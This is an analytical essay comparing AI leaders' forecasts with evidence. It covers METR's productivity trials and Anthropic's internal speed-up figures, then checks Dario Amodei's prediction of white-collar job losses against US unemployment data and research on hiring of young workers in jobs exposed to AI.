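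METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but couldn't get a reliable estimate of the speed-up from AI. METR (2026) reported that more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the developers who benefit most stay away, the measured speed-up will be too low. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more, in a passage quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

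*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) analysed the new data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. Both numbers are probably too low for the same reason.

Amodei's own estimate was also modest. He told Patel in February 2026 that coding models gave perhaps a 15% to 20% "total factor speed up", compared with about 5% six months earlier. He didn't define the term, but he seemed to mean the overall pace of an AI lab's work. Only weeks before, an Anthropic spokesperson had said that Claude wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code. When Patel brought up METR's trial, Amodei replied that the gains at Anthropic were "really unambiguous" and that the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. But commercial pressure doesn't make people good at judging their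 own speed, and the developers in METR's trial were confident too.

Anthropic's employees gave a far higher number. In March 2026 the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview, compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, citing METR's research on overestimates. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

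The two estimates can both be right because they measure different things. An employee who produces four times as much still has to wait for experiments to finish and for colleagues to make decisions. If the fourfold gain applied to half of research time, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of 1.6 times.

Anthropic reported in its prospectus that the average daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Europa Press. This figure measures the volume of code, not how much faster engineers work, and a long program counts for more than a short one that does the same job.

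The 45-fold figure also fits poorly with Anthropic's June statement that the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Either output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, or the two figures count different things. For example, a few people running huge numbers of agents could raise an average without changing what the typical engineer does. Anthropic called even the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

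In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Anthropic's own models rated the work, using a scale developed by Epoch AI. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that the share had been 1% in March. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work in August, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

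This comes closer than code share to the upper part of Amodei's ladder, but it doesn't measure speed-up. Claude might lead a quarter of the work partly because employees give it projects they would once have dropped. Claude models may also overstate Claude's role. OpenAI's results could have a similar problem because it used an AI classifier to judge its research intern.

In October 2026, METR examined the speed-up at Anthropic with a high level of access to the company. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Anthropic wrote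 in its amended prospectus that it might imminently reach what its safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, but this referred to models it expected to have in the future, not the ones it already had.

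## Amodei's claim that AI would remove white-collar jobs

Amodei treated programming as an early case of what he expected to happen to all office work. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, working together like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Five months later, according to the CFR transcript, he told Froman that he expected models to be able to do "any remote work that humans do" in two to four years, including tasks that take weeks or months. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent".

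In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei when an AI video editor would be as good as a person who had worked for him for six months. Amodei said it was "more like a 50/50 thing" that this would arrive within one to two years, or perhaps one to three. Neither this forecast period nor his earlier one has begun yet, but both end in early 2029, so he seems to have kept the date and lowered the odds. He may not have meant either number that exactly, since he also said he had "very high conviction" that the technology would arrive within a few years.

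Both forecasts are about what models will be able to do. Amodei made his best-known forecast about job losses in May 2025, between the dates of those two.

### The May 2025 forecast

Amodei gave the forecast in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. In the journalists' summary, AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10-20% within one to five years. They quote Amodei describing a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs", and add that this is "one very possible scenario" in his mind.

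The window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. "Could" leaves the probability open, as "may" did in Altman's forecast, so Amodei would not strictly be proved wrong if the job losses had not happened by 2030. He used firmer wording in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) lists massive job loss among the essay's warnings and quotes him as writing that AI "will disrupt" jobs, though a disrupted job does not necessarily disappear.

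The unemployment figures are enormous. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the US labour force was 170.7 million people in October 2026. With a labour force of that size, the forecast works out as follows:

| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Increase from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% (October 2026) | 7.1 million | |
| 10% | 17.1 million | 10 million |
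| 20% | 34.1 million | 27 million |

The two parts of the forecast don't quite match. If half of all entry-level white-collar jobs disappeared and everyone who lost one kept looking for work, there would have to have been 20 million such jobs for the number of unemployed people to rise by 10 million. A rise of 27 million would require 54 million such jobs, almost a third of the labour force. Unemployment of 20% would therefore probably require heavy losses among experienced staff or in other kinds of work too.

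### From training to lost jobs

Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, explained that same month how reinforcement learning could lead to automation on this scale. Neither runs a company, but their argument is more detailed than anything Amodei told Axios. In an interview with Patel, Douglas forecast a "drop-in white collar worker", an AI that a firm could put into an existing office job. He thought it very likely within two years and "almost overdetermined" within five.

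They argued that this would happen even if algorithms stopped improving and models never learned to generalize well, because a lab could collect data on office tasks and train a model on them one at a time. Recordings of people's screens, for example, could teach a model enough to finish a task occasionally, and RL could then make it succeed more often. Douglas thought long tasks might be easier to score than short ones, because a program can check the outcome, such as whether a website stays up or makes money, without judging each step.

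Patel asked whether the extra computation needed for long tasks would slow training. Bricken replied that models could practice the hard parts separately, as people do. Douglas accepted that some work can go no faster than a natural process, such as cell growth, but thought labs could run enough attempts in parallel for many other tasks.

Their argument is mainly economic. If a million people do a job that pays $60,000 a year, their employers spend $60 billion a year on wages. A lab could spend $1 billion on data and training for that job and recover it from less than 2% of a year's wages. If only 500 people do the job, the annual wage bill is $30 million and the same investment would not be worthwhile. The argument is convincing for common tasks with checkable results but much weaker for the specialized judgements in Patel's example of the biologist, and many office jobs involve both.

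Douglas also said he would be "extremely surprised" if there were no reasonably robust computer-use agents by May 2026. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from perhaps 15% to 65-70% in a year and a quarter, but that unreliable computer use was still holding up deployment.

Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic researchers predict a ‘pretty terrible decade’ for humans*, quoted Douglas as predicting "a drop in white-collar workers", which turns his forecast about a product into one about employment. Douglas was also worried about employment. His "pretty terrible decade" is one in which AI has taken office jobs but has not yet produced new medicines or capable robots.

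### Amodei's later statements, and other views

Amodei's tone has changed several times since the Axios interview. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*). Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. If AI can do those other tasks too, displaced workers have fewer places to go, and Amodei warned of a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay.

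Amodei sounded more hopeful at a press event on financial services in May 2026. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because cheaper use raised demand by more than efficiency saved.

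Whether this protects jobs depends on how much demand grows. Suppose AI makes lawyers ten times as productive and legal work becomes much cheaper. If clients then want ten times as much of it, law firms need as many lawyers as before, but if demand only triples, they need 30% as many. Even when total employment holds up, a first-year associate who loses document review work may not get the new work. The paradox also assumes that people still do part of the job. Once AI can do the last 10% too, it can meet the extra demand without more lawyers.

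Amodei added the caveat that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy in unusual ways. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In a footnote, he said AI's pace might overwhelm the Jevons paradox. He proposed tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs, wage insurance that pays people part of the difference when they have to take a worse-paid job, and long-term income support if demand for labour falls permanently.

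Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei either changed his mind in May or found it politically useful to sound more optimistic. A simpler explanation is that his hopeful remarks and his warnings describe different stages of the same forecast. In March 2025 he had already said that AI would first make programmers more productive and later take over the rest of their work. He has never settled how long the first stage will last, and the whole jobs forecast depends on that.

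Altman also expects large job losses, but he is more confident that people will adapt. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote of "whole classes of jobs going away" while the world became rich enough to consider new policies. In a 2024 essay that Axios quotes, he wrote that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable. Neither essay gives a number or date for job losses, so they can't be compared with Amodei's 10-20% figure.

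Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was more sceptical. He said AI would affect every job, but that workers were more likely to lose theirs to a colleague who uses AI than to AI alone. Even then, if one person with AI can do the work of three and demand stays the same, two people lose their jobs.

### Unemployment so far

The most direct challenge to Amodei's forecast comes from Peter McCrory, Anthropic's own head of economics. In July 2026, he argued that AI had not had a significant impact on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. He wrote that he didn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI".

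McCrory's main evidence is a comparison of unemployment in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) had introduced a measure called observed exposure, which combines what language models could do in theory with what people use them for, and gives more weight to automated uses. If AI were putting people out of work, unemployment should rise faster in highly exposed occupations than in others. This comparison is better than the national rate alone, because a recession or a rise in interest rates would usually hit both groups. McCrory found that unemployment had not worsened for highly exposed workers relative to others.

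Researchers at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reached the same result with a different measure of exposure. They found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Their agreement with McCrory matters because his measure relies partly on how people use his employer's product.

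The latest national figures also show no surge in unemployment, which fell to 4.0% in November 2026 from 4.5% a year earlier, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026). But Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, points out that the November fall came from people leaving the labour force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

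### Why weak hiring might not show up

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. People waiting for an employer to recall them do not need to have looked. In October 2026, 6 million people wanted a job but did not meet this definition.

Firms can also shrink their junior staff without dismissing anybody. Suppose a bank has 90 junior analysts, and a third leave or are promoted each year. If it stops hiring, it has 60 analysts after one year and 40 after two, so more than half its entry-level jobs are gone. If, of the 30 graduates it would have hired in the first year, 15 take other jobs, 10 go back to university and 5 keep looking, unemployment rises by only 5. Axios described a similar sequence in 2025, in which firms first leave vacancies unfilled and only later replace existing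 staff.

McCrory's comparison could miss these graduates. Statisticians assign unemployed people to an occupation by their last job, so someone who has never worked belongs to neither the exposed nor the unexposed group. In October 2026, 778,000 unemployed people were new entrants of this kind, about 11% of the total. A better test is whether young people are still getting jobs in exposed occupations.

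The evidence looks worse for young workers. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which they started jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI has averaged 14% lower since ChatGPT's release than in 2022. In less exposed occupations, the rate stayed at around 2% a month. TechInformed notes that the 14% result was barely statistically significant, and that some of the young workers who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or returned to school.

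Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford had reported a similar pattern in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Because they compared workers within the same firm, a bad year for a whole company can't easily explain the gap. A firm might still cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI, such as having hired too many during the pandemic. McCrory accepts that hiring of young people in exposed roles has softened.

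High interest rates may also hold back hiring, because they make expansion more expensive. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cites interest rates and inflation as possible reasons for the weakness in hiring. But some white-collar employers are growing. Professional and business services, which includes cleaners and temporary staff as well as consultants, added 269,000 jobs in the year to October 2026.

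Adding the 6 million people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed would raise October's unemployment rate to about 7.4%, still well below the 10% at the low end of Amodei's forecast. Even the 7.4% includes everyone out of work for reasons unrelated to AI. He named the right group, and the evidence on young workers is consistent with the start of what he described, but nothing yet shows losses on the scale he forecast.

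### Whether slow adoption explains the gap

Amodei attributes the delay to diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms after it becomes available. He told Patel that models' capabilities are growing fast, and that firms' use of them is also growing fast but lags behind. A developer at a start-up can install Claude Code in minutes. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it first, managers have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and someone has to plan the rollout to 3,000 developers. Amodei said large companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, but were still months behind start-ups.

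Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He argued that hiring a person is also slow and risky, yet firms do it all the time and pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages worldwide. An AI should be easier to hire, because it can read a company's messages and files in minutes, share what it learns with other copies and come already vetted. If firms still prefer people, it is probably because the AI isn't as good.

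The comparison with hiring is a little unfair, since firms have had generations to work out contracts, training and liability for human staff and are only starting to do so for agents. Patel's own experience gives him a better argument. He has spent years building AI tools for text-only tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and he runs the business, so no legal department can block him. He said the models do "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he still hires people because he can teach them to improve. Slow procurement can't explain his choice. Epoch's tests, in which the best models failed to meet the standard for an employee, also suggest that limited capability is still part of the problem.

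Amodei acts on his belief that AI will take time to spread through the economy. He told Patel that Anthropic could not buy computing power as if its revenue would keep growing tenfold every year, because being wrong by one year could bankrupt it. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow the "country of geniuses" by one or two years, or conceivably five.

A delay of that length makes the jobs forecast harder to meet. If the technology arrives in early 2029, the late end of his 50/50 range, and takes two years to spread, the main effect on jobs would come in 2031, after the period in his Axios forecast ends. For half of entry-level white-collar jobs to disappear by May 2030, either the technology has to arrive sooner, or firms have to replace junior staff with AI well short of a "country of geniuses".
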